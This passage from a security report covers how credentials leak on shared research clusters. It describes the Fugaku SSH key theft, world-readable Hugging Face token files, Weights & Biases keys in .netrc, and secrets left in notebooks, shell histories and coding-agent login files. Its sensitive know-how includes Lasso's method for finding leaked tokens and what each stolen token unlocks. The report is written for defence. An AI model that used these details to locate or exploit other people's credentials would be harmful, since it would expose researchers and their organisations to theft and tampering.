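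It is unclear how much of this delay RIKEN could have avoided, because it has not said when it first realised that the intruders had gone through home directories. According to Seki, RIKEN found the missing administrator key on Saturday and on Sunday identified the status page as the way in. It could have sent a general warning on Friday evening, but it may have had no evidence then that users' keys were involved.

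News of the warning email spread on X on Sunday, before RIKEN had announced anything. Users posted that somebody had read files in Fugaku home directories and that private keys might have leaked. On Monday, RIKEN confirmed that it had sent the email but said it was still investigating whether anything had leaked (钱 2026, *日研究所承认“富岳”超算遭非法访问*, Xinhua). RIKEN published its first report the same day.

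The number of keys became public four days later. GameBusiness.jp's *「富岳」不正アクセス、他機関につながる秘密鍵430件に持ち出しの痕跡* (2026) says that RIKEN was by then contacting the affected owners individually, asking them to revoke each key at its destination and get a new one. Until then, users had received only a general request covering any credential they had ever stored on Fugaku. That request was still useful because it also covered access keys and anything RIKEN's log analysis had missed.

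The theft of personal data makes such messages riskier. Anyone with a list of Fugaku users, their institutions and their phone numbers can write a convincing email about the incident, and many recipients would be expecting one. RIKEN warned users not to open links or attachments in suspicious messages sent in its name, and said it never asks for passwords by email.

RIKEN also switched off the public status page, according to ServerNews' *Из систем суперкомпьютера Fugaku украдены сотни закрытых ключей* (2026). Before restarting Fugaku, it plans to separate public services from the management network, rebuild the affected servers and introduce security measures that use AI. Within days of the announcement, Katsunari Yoshioka, a professor at Yokohama National University, had asked whether RIKEN had properly isolated key internal systems from those open to the internet. Fugaku was still out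 of service on 3 December, with no date for its return.

Low spending on security may be part of the explanation. 凤凰网's *日本顶级超算“富岳”遭入侵，4597人信息或遭泄露* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of reporting by Nikkei Asia, puts Fugaku's operating costs for the 2026 financial year at about 14 billion yen (roughly $88 million). RIKEN said this included security, but acknowledged that it spent little on it compared with utilities and other running costs. A larger budget might have paid for people to look for a bad combination of settings, though they would not necessarily have found it.

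All of these plans should make it harder for the next intruder to reach Fugaku's internal servers, but they don't reduce the number of outside keys an intruder would find in researchers' home directories.

### Doors that RIKEN could not close

RIKEN cancelled every user's public login key on 15 November, which stopped the matching private keys from opening Fugaku. This was a sensible precaution because the intruders had altered the machine's servers. As with Bath's cluster in 2020, it did not affect the stolen keys' access to other systems. 日本時事新聞 explains that the supercomputer or cloud service that accepts a key has to stop accepting it.

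RIKEN could not easily list all those destinations either. The SSH files in a home directory suggest where a key might work, but they may be out of date or incomplete. To be certain, RIKEN would have had to try each key on machines at other institutions, as it accused the intruders of doing. It could instead have sent those institutions the fingerprints of the stolen keys so their administrators could search for the matching public keys. The press accounts of its reports do not mention whether it did.

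Kyoto University acted without such a list. On the day the intrusion became public, its information technology institute decided to turn on multi-factor authentication for the university's supercomputer, 凤凰网 reports. As at ARCHER in 2020, a key alone would no longer be enough to log in. The university did this to keep attackers from using private keys leaked from Fugaku.

Unlike revoking keys one by one, it doesn't require anyone to identify the stolen ones. It protects the account of a researcher who missed RIKEN's email or has forgotten that an old key exists. But it inconveniences every user of the machine, including those who have never used Fugaku.

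Multi-factor authentication protects a site only after the site turns it on. Kyoto made its decision at least three days after the intruders finished collecting keys, so the university would also need to check its earlier logins. No published account says whether anyone tried a Fugaku key there.

RIKEN has not named the systems that the intruders tried to enter or said whether any attempt succeeded. Its logs may record a connection from Fugaku to a particular address, but not necessarily what happened at the other end. If the intruders used a copied key from somewhere else, Fugaku would have no record of the connection. The receiving institutions would have to find those logins in their own records, among the same researchers' ordinary logins. RIKEN said it was working with them to find out whether there was further damage, and by 3 December it had not confirmed any misuse of the keys beyond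 the attempted connections.

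## The Hugging Face token file

Researchers who use Hugging Face from a cluster usually log in with a bearer token. The site's Python library, huggingface_hub, saves the token to a file in the home directory. Until May 2026, it created that file with permissions that let every other user read it on many systems.

### What a login writes to disk

Anyone can download most public models without a token. Private models require one, and so do gated models such as Meta's Llama family, which users can download only after accepting a licence. The library includes a command-line tool whose login command, described in Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)*, goes through these steps:

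1. It checks whether the user is already logged in. If so, it prints a message and stops, unless the user has told it to force a new login.
2. The user approves the login in a browser or pastes in a token created on the Hugging Face website.
3. The tool checks that the token is valid.
4. It saves the token under a name in a file called stored_tokens, in the folder ~/.cache/huggingface (the tilde stands for the home directory).
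5. If the user has asked for it, the tool passes a copy to git, a program that many people use to upload and download code and models.
6. It writes the token to a second file in the same folder, called simply token. This is now the active token.

Both files are plain text. The token file contains only the token, while stored_tokens lists every token the researcher has saved on that machine, each under its name, so that the researcher can switch between them. Hugging Face recommends a separate token for each machine or use, so that the researcher can cancel one without affecting the others. If a researcher saves several tokens on the same cluster, anyone who can read stored_tokens gets them all.

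Older versions of the login command asked whether to give git a copy of the token, with yes as the default. According to the current documentation, git gets a copy only when the user adds an option to the command. The documentation's example uses git's "store" feature, which keeps credentials unencrypted in another file in the home directory. Deleting the Hugging Face folder by hand does not remove this copy, which is easy to forget.

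Logging out deletes the tokens stored on the machine. To make a token stop working, its owner has to delete or refresh it in their account settings.

### Where the library looks for a token

Once a researcher has logged in, the library finds the token automatically when their jobs run. It first checks for an environment variable called HF_TOKEN (or an older name for the same setting), then reads the token file. If neither exists, it tries the secret store of Google Colab, a hosted notebook service. Until June 2026, it checked Colab first, according to Hugging Face's *[v1.19.0] Trusted Publishers, hf:// URIs, and expose-ports for Jobs*. The change makes no difference on an ordinary cluster.

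Setting HF_TOKEN overrides the token file but does not delete it, so a researcher who switches to the environment variable may leave a working token on disk for years. Setting the variable often creates another copy of the token. *Using Hugging Face on ARC systems*, Virginia Tech's guide for its cluster users, suggests writing the token into .bashrc, a startup file in the home directory. The Hugging Face library does not manage that file, so its fix for the token files did not protect tokens saved there.

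By default, the library sends the token with every request, even for public models that don't need it. According to Hugging Face's *Environment variables*, this prevents errors when researchers request private or gated models, but it also means they can't tell from a successful job whether it needed the token. Someone who only downloads public models could remove the token from the cluster.

### The change in version 1.16.0

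Before version 1.16.0, the library created both files without setting a mode, so under the common umask of 022 the files got mode 644 and a newly created parent folder got 755. Hugging Face's *[v1.16.0] Together goes multimodal on Inference Providers, CLI improvements, and token security*, the release notes for that version, acknowledged that this left tokens "world-readable on most systems".

The contributor JAE0Y2N wrote the fix and submitted it as pull request 4234 (a proposed code change). The library now sets permissions to 600 on the files and 700 on their folder each time it saves a token. Hugging Face noted that comparable tools from GitHub, Amazon and Google did the same. NetBSD (2026), an operating system project that packages the library, dates the release to 21 May 2026.

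*huggingface-hub is vulnerable to Information Disclosure* (2026), by the security firm Aikido, lists versions 0.10.0 to 1.15.0 as affected and rates the problem a medium risk. Neither Aikido nor Hugging Face reported any thefts. A medium rating makes sense for software that runs mostly on laptops and single-user servers, where an attacker would first have to get onto the machine. On a cluster, however, hundreds of people may already have accounts.

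Even there, other users could not reach the token if the home directory was closed to them or if another program had already made the .cache folder private.

Upgrading the library does not fix the permissions on existing token files. Hugging Face wrote that old installations would "converge to safe permissions on the next token save", but a researcher who pasted in a token in 2024 may have had no reason to save it again, since jobs only read the file. Tokens from a browser login are probably safer in this respect, because the library renews them automatically and presumably saves each new one.

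Since March 2026, Hugging Face's login command has stopped early for users who are already logged in, which makes this problem harder to notice. A researcher could upgrade to get the fix, run the command and see a message confirming that they are logged in, yet the token file would still have mode 644. They have to force a new login or change the file modes by hand. Neither helps if somebody has already copied the token, so a researcher whose file was open to others should also replace the token.

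Old versions also remain in use. The library had reached version 1.31.0 by September 2026, but *huggingface-hub*, its page in the EESSI software collection shared by European clusters, lists version 1.2.4. A researcher who logs in for the first time with that version will still create a token file with default permissions.

### The HF_HOME trap

The library stores downloaded models in the same folder as the token, and models are large. Dartmouth's *Transformers & HuggingFace on the Cluster* puts a single large language model at 10 to 70 GB, enough to fill a home directory on the university's cluster. Many cluster operators therefore tell users to set HF_HOME, an environment variable that changes the location of the whole folder. C3SE's *HuggingFace* advises users of the Swedish AI cluster Alvis to point HF_HOME at their project storage, and Boston University also directs its users to a project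 folder.

HF_HOME sets where both the token and the models are stored. If a researcher moves the existing folder to project storage, the token moves with it. If they only set the variable to the new location, the library won't find a token there and they have to log in again, which leaves one copy in the home directory and another in project storage. Project storage is meant for sharing, so the new copy may lose the protection of a closed home directory.

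How much this matters depends on the folder they choose. Dartmouth's guide uses a folder named after the user in temporary storage, and mentions that having the token there too is convenient for batch jobs. Sigma2's *Models, Datasets, Caches, and Overlays on Olivia*, a guide to Norway's Olivia supercomputer, also gives each user their own folder within the project area in its usual layout. But it recommends a shared location when several people need the same models, and its example puts HF_HOME in the same folder as the model cache. A group that follows both pieces of advice will put its tokens in the shared folder.

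Suppose a researcher creates a folder called hf in their lab's shared storage, sets HF_HOME to it and logs in to Hugging Face. The storage system assigns new files to the lab's group, as shared areas usually do. The researcher's umask is 007, which *User Groups & Shared Directories on Biowulf/Helix* recommends for group folders on the US National Institutes of Health cluster because it lets colleagues edit one another's files. The table compares the result with what happens under the more common umask of 022.

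| | Before 1.16.0, umask 007 | Before 1.16.0, umask 022 | 1.16.0 or later, either umask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folder hf | 770 | 755 | 700 |
| token and stored_tokens | 660 | 644 | 600 |
| Who can read the tokens | The whole lab | The whole lab, and anyone else who can reach the folder | Only the researcher |
| Who can use the cached models | The whole lab | The whole lab, and anyone else who can reach the folder | Only the researcher |

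With umask 007 and an old version, colleagues can also overwrite the token. Even if the lab trusts all its members, an intruder who steals one member's password can read the tokens of everyone who has logged in through that folder.

The lab's members may share tokens by accident. If they all set HF_HOME to this folder, there is only one active token, and everybody's jobs use the account of whoever logged in last. A newcomer who runs the login command may see a message that they are "already logged in", when the login is actually a colleague's. The stored_tokens file also accumulates the whole lab's tokens, because the library adds each new token to the existing list.

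Version 1.16.0 protects the token but locks colleagues out of the shared cache. The models are in a subfolder of hf, so when the library sets hf to 700, nobody else can reach them, whatever the modes of the model files. Colleagues' jobs that used to work now fail with permission errors. The researcher can reopen the folder without exposing the tokens, because the token files stay at 600, but the next token save closes the folder again.

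The fix can also fail in a shared folder, because on Unix only a file's owner or root can change its mode. If the head of the lab created hf, another member's login can't set it to 700. This is harmless if the login creates a new token file, because the member owns that file and the library can set it to 600. But if a colleague's token file is already there with mode 660, the login writes the new token into that file, and the whole lab can still read the token.

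It is simpler to keep the token and the models apart. Researchers can leave HF_HOME alone and set HF_HUB_CACHE, which moves the downloaded models but not the token. Other large files, including processed datasets and a download cache that Hugging Face limits to 10 GB by default, need their own settings, so cluster guides understandably prefer to set only HF_HOME. Researchers who keep using HF_HOME can set HF_TOKEN_PATH to a location in their home directory. *Support `HF_TOKEN_PATH` as environment variable (#2185)* added this setting, and the library keeps stored_tokens in the same folder as the token file.

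Few of the cluster guides explain this. *More on Hugging Face*, from Leiden University's ALICE cluster, mentions HF_TOKEN_PATH, but mainly so that users who clear out the cache don't delete their token. Aalto RSE's *Setting up Hugging Face*, course material from a Finnish university, warns that HF_HOME contains authentication tokens. Its example is meant to keep the token in the home directory, but it puts the file's path in HF_TOKEN, which should contain the token itself. The library would send that path to Hugging Face as if it were a token. A student who deletes the line to get the example working will have the token back in HF_HOME.

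The Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit, maintains one model cache for its entire cluster. Its guide, *How to use the global Hugging Face model cache*, describes two ways to use it. Researchers can name the cache in their code each time they load a model, which leaves the token where it was, or they can set HF_HOME to the global folder. If they log in after setting HF_HOME, the library will try to save the token in that folder. Whether it succeeds depends on the folder's permissions, which the guide does not specify.

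### What a stolen token opens

The damage depends on the token's role, which the researcher chose when creating it, and on the organisations they belong to. Many research groups and companies keep unreleased models in an organisation account on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes three roles. Organisations can restrict them through policies, which Hugging Face's *Tokens Management* sets out:

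| Role | What a thief can do by default | If the organisation accepts only fine-grained tokens | If the organisation requires approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Download everything the owner can, including organisations' private models and datasets | No access to that organisation | No access to that organisation |
| Write | The same, and change anything the owner can change | No access to that organisation | No access to that organisation |
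| Fine-grained | Only what the owner selected | Only what the owner selected | Only what the owner selected, once an administrator has approved the token |

For a lab with unreleased models, a read token may be the worst kind to lose, even though it can't change anything. A thief can use it to download private models, and revoking the token afterwards does not get the copies back. Read tokens also work for inference, so a thief may be able to run models through Hugging Face's services on the owner's account.

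With a write token, a thief can also replace a model that other people download. Tenable (2025), a security firm, found a privileged token written into the code of a public project. It warned that models from three Hugging Face organisations (llms-lab, LongVa and Evo-LMM) should be considered untrusted until the problem was fixed. Tenable had asked the project for a security contact in April and May 2025, and reported a lack of response.

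Someone who steals a token can find out what it gives access to by calling a Hugging Face function that returns the owner's identity, the token's permissions and the organisations the owner belongs to.

The most common task on a cluster is downloading a gated model, which requires only a fine-grained token with permission to read that model. Someone who steals this token can download the model, but they could probably have got access by accepting the licence themselves.

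### Lasso's search for exposed tokens in 2023

The best evidence of what researchers' tokens could open comes from tokens that people had published by mistake. *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023) describes how the security firm Lasso searched for them on Hugging Face and GitHub in November 2023. GitHub found thousands of matches for the pattern of a Hugging Face token but showed only the first 100, so Lasso searched separately for each possible pair of letters at the start of the token. This kept each set of results small enough to read in full. Lasso then submitted each token to Hugging Face's identity function to check whether it still worked and what it opened.

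Lasso found 1,681 valid tokens, which gave it access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google. Of the users whose tokens were exposed, 655 had tokens with write permission, and 77 of those users could write to an organisation's repositories. (TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models* attributes the 655 tokens to organisations, but Lanyado's report attributes them to users.) Lasso could have altered Meta's Llama 2, the BigScience Workshop's BLOOM and EleutherAI's Pythia, all from organisations whose models had millions of downloads. To prove it, Lasso created a model repository called "test" in Meta's Llama organisation. It also had write access to 14 datasets with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month, and could have copied more than 10,000 private models.

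Lasso looked only at public websites, so these figures don't measure how many tokens have leaked from clusters. People who publish a token by accident may also be less careful than average about choosing its role. The study is more useful as evidence of how much access a single token could give. If the 655 users had one token each, about 39% of the valid tokens could be used to change or replace models or datasets, which requires more access than downloading a model.

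Lasso also found a flaw in Hugging Face's controls. Hugging Face had retired an older kind of token that belonged to a whole organisation, and its library blocked logins with these tokens. But the library ran on the user's computer, so Lasso could edit out the check. The old tokens still gave read access, though not write access, and Lasso used one to download a private Microsoft model. Hugging Face fixed the flaw after Lasso reported it. Lasso also notified the affected users and organisations, and many revoked their tokens the same day.

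### Narrower tokens and organisation policies

Lanyado complained that Hugging Face was not actively protecting users whose tokens had leaked, and urged it to scan for leaked tokens. Hugging Face has since allowed anyone who finds a leaked token to cancel it. It has also introduced fine-grained tokens, which limit the damage when a leak goes unnoticed.

Setting up a fine-grained token used to require choosing individual permissions, which may have put some people off. Since 14 July 2026, users have been able to start from a preset: Read-Only, Inference, Write, CI/CD (for automated software pipelines) or Full Access. Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026) also describes a web link that opens the form with a preset already selected. A cluster's instructions could therefore give every new user a link to the form with Read-Only selected, whereas many instructions now just tell users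 to create a token. A token made with the Full Access preset would still be called fine-grained, but it would grant far more access than a download needs.

By default, organisations accept read and write tokens. Only those on the paid Team and Enterprise plans can require fine-grained tokens or administrator approval, so an academic lab with a free account has to ask its members to choose narrow tokens and trust that they do. Administrators on the paid plans can also see a list of the tokens with access to their organisation and spot ones that nobody has used or replaced for a long time.

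After a theft, an administrator on an Enterprise plan can permanently revoke a member's token for that organisation. The token still works everywhere else, including on the member's own private models, until the member deletes it or somebody cancels it everywhere. A thief can use a token that an administrator has already approved, because it is still a bearer token.

Enterprise organisations can also use service accounts for automated work. Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) announced these accounts on 12 June. They belong to the organisation and can hold only fine-grained tokens. A lab could use one for a training pipeline that uploads models, so the job would not need a researcher's personal token. The service account's token would still have to be stored on the cluster, but a thief who copied it would not get into the researcher's own account or any other organisation the researcher belongs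 to.

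## The Weights & Biases key in .netrc

Weights & Biases, an experiment-tracking service, saves its key in .netrc, a plain text file in the home directory that can hold logins for any number of remote hosts. Programs unrelated to experiment tracking also read this file, often without the researcher knowing. The Hugging Face library instead keeps its tokens in its own files.

An experiment tracker records training runs so that researchers can compare them in a web browser. It stores each run's settings, measurements such as loss and accuracy, processor load, and any files the researcher uploads. In *Google Cloud Next 2026*, Weights & Biases claims to have more than 1,500 customers, over 30 of which build foundation models.

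*Track Experiments with Weights & Biases (WandB)*, a guide from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, includes a typical training script. The job opens a run when it starts, then sends its loss and accuracy to Weights & Biases after every batch of data. The service uses a key to identify the account these belong to, so every job that reports as it runs needs one.

### A format from the days of ftp

Kempner Institute's *Weights & Biases*, a guide for AI researchers at Harvard, shows what the entry in .netrc looks like. With a dummy key, it is:

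```
machine api.wandb.ai
  login user
  password NOT-A-REAL-KEY
```

The three lines give the remote machine, the username and the password. According to Python's *netrc*, the format comes from ftp, an old Unix program for copying files between machines. The tracker's key, a bearer token, takes the place of the password. It identifies the account by itself, so the username is always the word "user". This confused at least one researcher, brando (2022), who complained on the company's forum that the tool had never asked for a username.

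Weights & Biases' *wandb login* describes how the login command finds a key. If the researcher doesn't supply one, the command looks in these places:

1. the environment variable WANDB_API_KEY
2. the tool's settings files
3. .netrc
4. a prompt, where the researcher can paste a key.

The command then appends a pasted key to .netrc and prints the file's location. Since August 2026 it has checked the key with the service before saving it, according to the release notes *pypi wandb 0.28.2*. Training jobs can log in automatically with a key from any of the first three places.

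The second step is easy to overlook. One settings file is in the home directory, but another can be in the project's folder. If a researcher puts a key in the project's settings file and shares the folder, colleagues can read the key. Their runs may also go to that researcher's account, because the settings file takes priority over their own .netrc.

Weights & Biases does not document the mode that the login command gives .netrc, so researchers should check it after logging in and set it to 600 if necessary. The Kempner Institute also lets users write the entry by hand. A file created that way will usually have mode 644 under the common umask of 022, and the institute's instructions don't mention changing the mode.

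Python's standard module for reading .netrc reports an error if the file contains passwords and other users can access it, but only when the program doesn't specify the file's location. The popular Python library `requests` does specify the location, so the module skips the check.

### Programs that read .netrc unasked

The cluster guide of UTS, a university in Sydney, recommends .netrc for downloads because other users can see a password typed into a command. The download program wget reads the file automatically. Git can use it too, according to the cloud hosting company Heroku. Requests reads it whenever a program contacts a website without specifying a login. A script that only downloads a public dataset may therefore open the file containing the tracker key.

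This is normally harmless, because the Requests library sends a login only to the host named in the entry. In June 2025, however, its developers disclosed that a specially written web address could make Requests look up the login for one host and send it to another, which an attacker might control. This could happen because Requests worked out which entry to use separately from which server to contact. OSV's *CVE-2024-47081* (2025) rates the flaw 5.3 out of 10, a medium severity, and lists version 2.32.4 as the fix.

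The attack worked only if a program on the victim's account opened the attacker's address and .netrc had an entry for the host that the attacker named in that address, as Snyk's *Insertion of Sensitive Information Into Sent Data Affecting requests package, versions [0,2.32.4)* (2025) notes. The second condition gives users of a popular tracker little protection. The Weights & Biases login command creates an entry for the same host for everybody who uses the public service, so an attacker can guess that the entry exists without knowing anything about a particular researcher. Training scripts could meet the first condition, since they often download files from long lists of addresses that other people compiled.

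*CVE-2024-47081* (Genevois Informatique, 2025) says the flaw's CVE number was reserved in September 2024, so somebody had probably reported it about nine months before the fix. Old copies of requests may remain much longer on a cluster, where one researcher can have a separate Python environment for each project. Researchers who can't upgrade can set requests to ignore .netrc, but the same setting makes it ignore proxy environment variables, which jobs on some clusters need to reach the internet.

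Sharing the file also causes trouble when programs write to it. Until August 2026, the tracker's login command could remove or corrupt entries for other machines. In an undated forum thread, *Wandb disable local api key storage*, zqbi asked how to stop the tool from saving a key on a server where several people used one account and each person's key overwrote the last. The company's support staff first suggested passing the key in the code, which still saved it. They then suggested having the script delete .netrc when it finished, which would also delete every other login in the file.

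The tool accepts a variable called NETRC that changes the file's location, so people who share an account could each use a separate file. They would then stop overwriting one another's keys, but they could still read them.

Security guidelines tend to recommend removing .netrc. Tenable's *6.2.11 Ensure users' .netrc Files are not group or world accessible* recommends complete removal, or strict permissions where people need the file. It also warns administrators that changing users' files without notice can cause outages. A sudden clean-up would probably cause one on a cluster where jobs rely on .netrc to report their results.

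### What clusters tell their users to do

Mila tells researchers to log in once on a login node and leave the key in .netrc for later jobs. The Kempner Institute also directs its users to .netrc. If the file's mode is 600, other users of the cluster can't read it.

The Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which runs national clusters, gives riskier advice for jobs that report while they run. Its *Weights & Biases (wandb)* page suggests saving the key in .bash_profile, a startup file in the home directory, or writing it into the job script. In either case, the script passes the key to the login command on the command line, where other users may be able to read it. The login command also stores the key locally, so the researcher may end up with a second copy in .netrc.

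For this reason, Weights & Biases' *Manage API keys* warns against putting keys on the command line. The company's own software put them there until August 2026, when the company fixed two commands for running containers.

A key in a job script is copied along with the script. Slurm makes its own copy when the researcher submits the job, a colleague may borrow the script as a template, and the researcher may later publish it with a paper. Weights & Biases can also spread the key. According to an older copy of its documentation, *Can I get an academic plan as a student?*, it logs code by default and can upload a patch file of changes the researcher has not yet pushed to a shared repository. A key added to a script just before a run can therefore end up in the run's record, where teammates can read it.

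For shared machines, Weights & Biases first recommends the environment variable, but also suggests setting the key in the script as an option. However, its support staff, replying to andreakiro in *Sweep on remote cluster GPUs*, urged caution about writing keys into code because they could be exposed.

| Method | Does it keep the key from other users? | Where else the key may end up |
|---|---|---|
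| Log in once and use .netrc | Yes, if the file has mode 600 or the home directory is closed | Snapshots of the home directory |
| Save it in .bash_profile and pass it to the login command | Not while the command runs, unless the cluster hides command lines | .netrc, and programs started from the session |
| Write it into the job script and pass it to the login command | Same as above, and anyone who can read the script has the key | .netrc, and every copy of the script |
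| Type it into an environment variable for one session | Yes | The shell's command history |

None of these methods stops root, or malicious code running as the researcher, from reading the key while it is in use. Some scripts also send all environment variables to the tracker for debugging, including any that contain a key. Mila's example avoids this by sending only variables whose names begin with "SLURM".

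Weights & Biases generally advises using a secrets manager, a password manager or the operating system's keychain, and avoiding plain text configuration files, but its login command writes the key to one. Heroku had the same problem and has changed its default from .netrc to the keychain, using .netrc only when no keychain is available. That works well on a laptop, but nobody is there to unlock a keychain for a job running overnight, so trackers on clusters would probably still need the fallback.

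Offline mode may be the most underrated option. The Alliance's Trillium cluster has no internet access on its compute nodes, so jobs there save their measurements to disk and the researcher uploads them later from a login node. Only the upload requires the key, so the researcher could supply it for those few minutes and never store it on the cluster, though they couldn't watch the run's progress online.

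### What a stolen key opens

A personal key gives access to every organisation its owner belongs to, unless an organisation has restricted this. A researcher who works at a university and consults for a company may therefore expose both with one file. The key stays valid until somebody deletes it.

A thief with the key can read any run that the key's owner can, including its settings, results and logged code. A competitor could learn from these how to train an unreleased model and which ideas didn't work. Weights & Biases does not log examples from datasets by default, but researchers can upload them.

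The tracker may also hold the model itself. Researchers can save checkpoints, which are copies of a model made during training, as "artifacts", the tracker's term for stored files with a version history. Weights & Biases' *W&B SDK releases* describes the Python library's functions for uploading and downloading artifacts. A thief who finds a checkpoint can download it without getting into the cluster where the lab trained the model. Many labs upload only measurements, and for them a stolen key is much less serious.

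The same release notes mention a function for generating new API keys. Someone who deletes a stolen key should therefore also check their other keys for any they don't recognise. The website shows when each key was created and last used. Weights & Biases recommends replacing a key gradually when jobs depend on it, but deleting it at once if it has been exposed publicly. A stolen key should also be deleted at once, even though jobs still using it will lose access.

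### Jobs that come from the tracker

A stolen tracker key could also let an attacker back into a lab's computers if the lab uses Launch, a Weights & Biases feature for starting jobs from the website. Weights & Biases' *Set up Launch* explains that the lab runs a program called an agent on its own infrastructure. The agent checks a queue on the service for jobs and submits them to the lab's machines. The jobs can include code from a repository or an artifact.

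Each queue belongs to a team, and labs control who can add jobs by changing the team's membership, according to Weights & Biases' *How do I control who can push to a queue?*. So it seems that a thief with a team member's key could submit a job, which the agent would run inside the lab's infrastructure. The documentation doesn't describe such an attack or list every permission needed to submit a job. The consequences would depend on what the agent is allowed to do. On Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, the company's sample permissions let the agent create jobs and secrets and read the output of running programs.

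Most researchers on a Slurm cluster are probably not exposed to this, because logging measurements does not require an agent. The job connects to the service, and the documentation describes no way for the service to start programs on a machine where nobody has set up an agent. In August 2026 the company tightened how the agent handles values supplied by jobs and restricted where it can fetch code from. These changes reduce the risk from a malformed job, but the agent is still designed to run the code it receives.

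### Keys with a narrower reach

As on Hugging Face, labs can reduce the damage by giving jobs a key that belongs to a service account instead of a researcher. Weights & Biases' *Service accounts* describes keys limited to one team and keys that cover a whole organisation:

| Key | What it can reach |
|---|---|
| Personal | Every organisation the researcher belongs to, subject to their permissions |
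| Team service account | The team's projects, except restricted ones |
| Organisation service account | All teams' projects in the organisation, except restricted ones |

An organisation-wide key may give access to more of a lab's work than the personal key it replaces, so the team key is usually the better choice for training jobs. A job that reports measurements only needs to write to one project, but a team key can also read the others. An administrator can add either kind of service account to a restricted project, but a lab could keep its unreleased models in one and leave out the service account it uses for routine jobs.

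On the company's shared cloud service, service accounts require an enterprise plan. Enterprise customers can also refuse personal keys and accept only keys created for their organisation, so a key leaked from a researcher's other employer won't give access to their data. An academic group without such a plan has fewer ways to limit what someone can access with a stolen key.

Other trackers also keep credentials in the home directory, though not in a file shared with unrelated programs. Comet can read its key from an environment variable or from the plain text file .comet.config. MLflow, which labs often host themselves, can take a username and password from environment variables or from a credentials file in the .mlflow folder. Using separate files avoids the problem with requests and .netrc, but anyone who can read the researcher's files can still read the credentials. Comet's service accounts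 are a poor choice for a training job because, according to Comet's *Service accounts*, they have an administrator's full read and write access across the organisation.

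## Secrets left in notebooks, command histories and coding-agent files

The Hugging Face and Weights & Biases tools save a researcher's token by design, in files at documented locations. Other programs save secrets as a side effect of recording what the researcher types or sees on the screen. A token typed once can end up in half a dozen files, and deleting it from the obvious one leaves the other copies in place.

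### One token in a notebook cell

A Jupyter notebook holds code in separate cells, with the results of each cell below it. Researchers often use notebooks to explore data or try out a model, and much of the code is temporary. Boykis (2020), in *Securely storing configuration credentials in a Jupyter Notebook*, says this is why people often make the mistake of putting a password in a notebook, forgetting about it and committing the file to a shared repository.

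Suppose a researcher pastes a Hugging Face token into a cell to download a gated model. Several programs then make copies:

1. IPython, which runs the Python code in a notebook, saves the text of the cell in a database called history.sqlite in the home directory.
2. If the cell prints the token, Jupyter shows it again in the output.
3. Jupyter saves the code and the output together in the notebook file, which is plain text.
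4. When the researcher saves the notebook by hand, Jupyter also updates a checkpoint, a second copy in a hidden folder beside the notebook.
5. If the researcher commits the notebook to git, the repository keeps that version even after a later commit removes the token. Committing the whole folder can add the checkpoint too.

Deleting the cell affects each copy differently:

| Copy | What happens to the token after the researcher deletes the cell |
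|---|---|
| Notebook file | It disappears at the next save, unless another cell also printed it |
| Checkpoint | It stays until the next manual save, because automatic saves don't update the checkpoint |
| IPython's history | It stays indefinitely |
| Git repository | It stays in the earlier commit |
| Snapshot of the home directory | It stays until the cluster deletes the snapshot |

IPython's history database is the easiest copy to forget. Notebook users get it too, although according to *More on the IPython System* it is more useful in a terminal, because a notebook already keeps its own record. IPython's source code shows that the database has one column for each input as typed and another for the input after IPython has processed it, so running a cell containing a token once stores the token twice. By default, the database doesn't include output.

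IPython stores its history in an SQLite database, which can malfunction on network storage, where cluster home directories are kept. If IPython hangs, its developers suggest moving the history to a local disk, and their example puts it in /tmp. All users of a login node share that folder, and under the common umask of 022 the new file would normally have mode 644, so every other user of that machine could read what the researcher types into IPython from then on. Another IPython setting is safer because it keeps the history in memory and never writes it to disk.

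If the history database becomes corrupt, IPython renames the file and starts a new one. Someone who clears the current history may therefore miss an older file that contains the same token.

Notebook output can expose a token that the researcher never typed into the notebook. *Leaking Secrets in the Age of AI*, by the cloud security firm Wiz, describes a developer who loaded a key from an environment variable, as guides recommend, and then printed the configuration containing it. In a notebook, putting a variable's name on the last line of a cell is enough to display its value. Wiz also found diagnostic functions that listed API keys along with other settings.

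### One token on a command line

A token typed in a terminal command enters the shell history, a file that lets people search for and repeat earlier commands. Bash, the usual shell on clusters, writes the file when the session ends and gives it mode 600, which lets only the owner read or change it. Malicious code running under the researcher's account can still read the file, and sometimes looks for it. Bash keeps only the last 500 commands by default, although many people raise the limit. IPython saves its command history in a database that has no such limit.

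As with the Weights & Biases login, other users may also see the token while the command runs, and the tool may save it in its own file. Deleting the line from the history does not remove the token from that file.

Until October 2025, Codex, OpenAI's program for writing and editing code, let users give an API key as part of the login command. OpenAI's *Authentication* (2025) explains that this made the key more likely to end up in the shell history and could expose it in the system's information about running programs. Codex now reads the key from another program or a file. One of OpenAI's two examples uses a text file, which keeps the key out of the history but leaves it in that file until the user deletes it.

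### Login files of coding agents

Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are coding agents, programs that use a language model to read files, change them and run commands on the user's machine. Both work in a terminal, so a researcher can run them on a login node. They add three kinds of file that may contain secrets: the agent's saved login, its configuration for outside services, and a log of each session.

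According to Anthropic, Claude Code on Linux saves its login as plain text in a file with mode 600. On a Mac, it uses the encrypted Keychain, or a file if the Keychain is locked, as can happen in an SSH session. *Codex CLI Authentication* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a similar plain text file for Codex, which can use the operating system's keyring instead.

These files usually contain a short-lived access token and a refresh token, which the program uses to get new access tokens. Netwrix's *Your AI coding assistant is leaking secrets* (2026), a security firm's survey of 14 AI tools, reports that a Claude Code access token lasts about an hour. This limit gives little protection when the refresh token is in the same file. Anthropic replaces the refresh token as the program uses it, so a thief who uses a stolen one may eventually cause the owner's login to fail, which could alert the owner, but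 only after the thief has had access.

Unattended work pushes people towards keeping coding-agent credentials in plain text files, as it does with other credentials. OpenAI tells users who want to run Codex on a remote machine without a browser to store credentials in a file instead of the keyring. It limits this advice to trusted private machines, which hardly describes a cluster with hundreds of users. Anthropic offers a long-lived token for scripts, which Netwrix says lasts a year. GitHub Copilot stores credentials in a plain text file on Linux if the system has no keyring service, which is probably the case on many login nodes.

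### Configuration for connected tools

Many agents connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a language model use databases, chat systems and other tools. Each connection runs through a program called an MCP server, which often needs a key. One configuration file may therefore hold keys for GitHub, Slack and a database.

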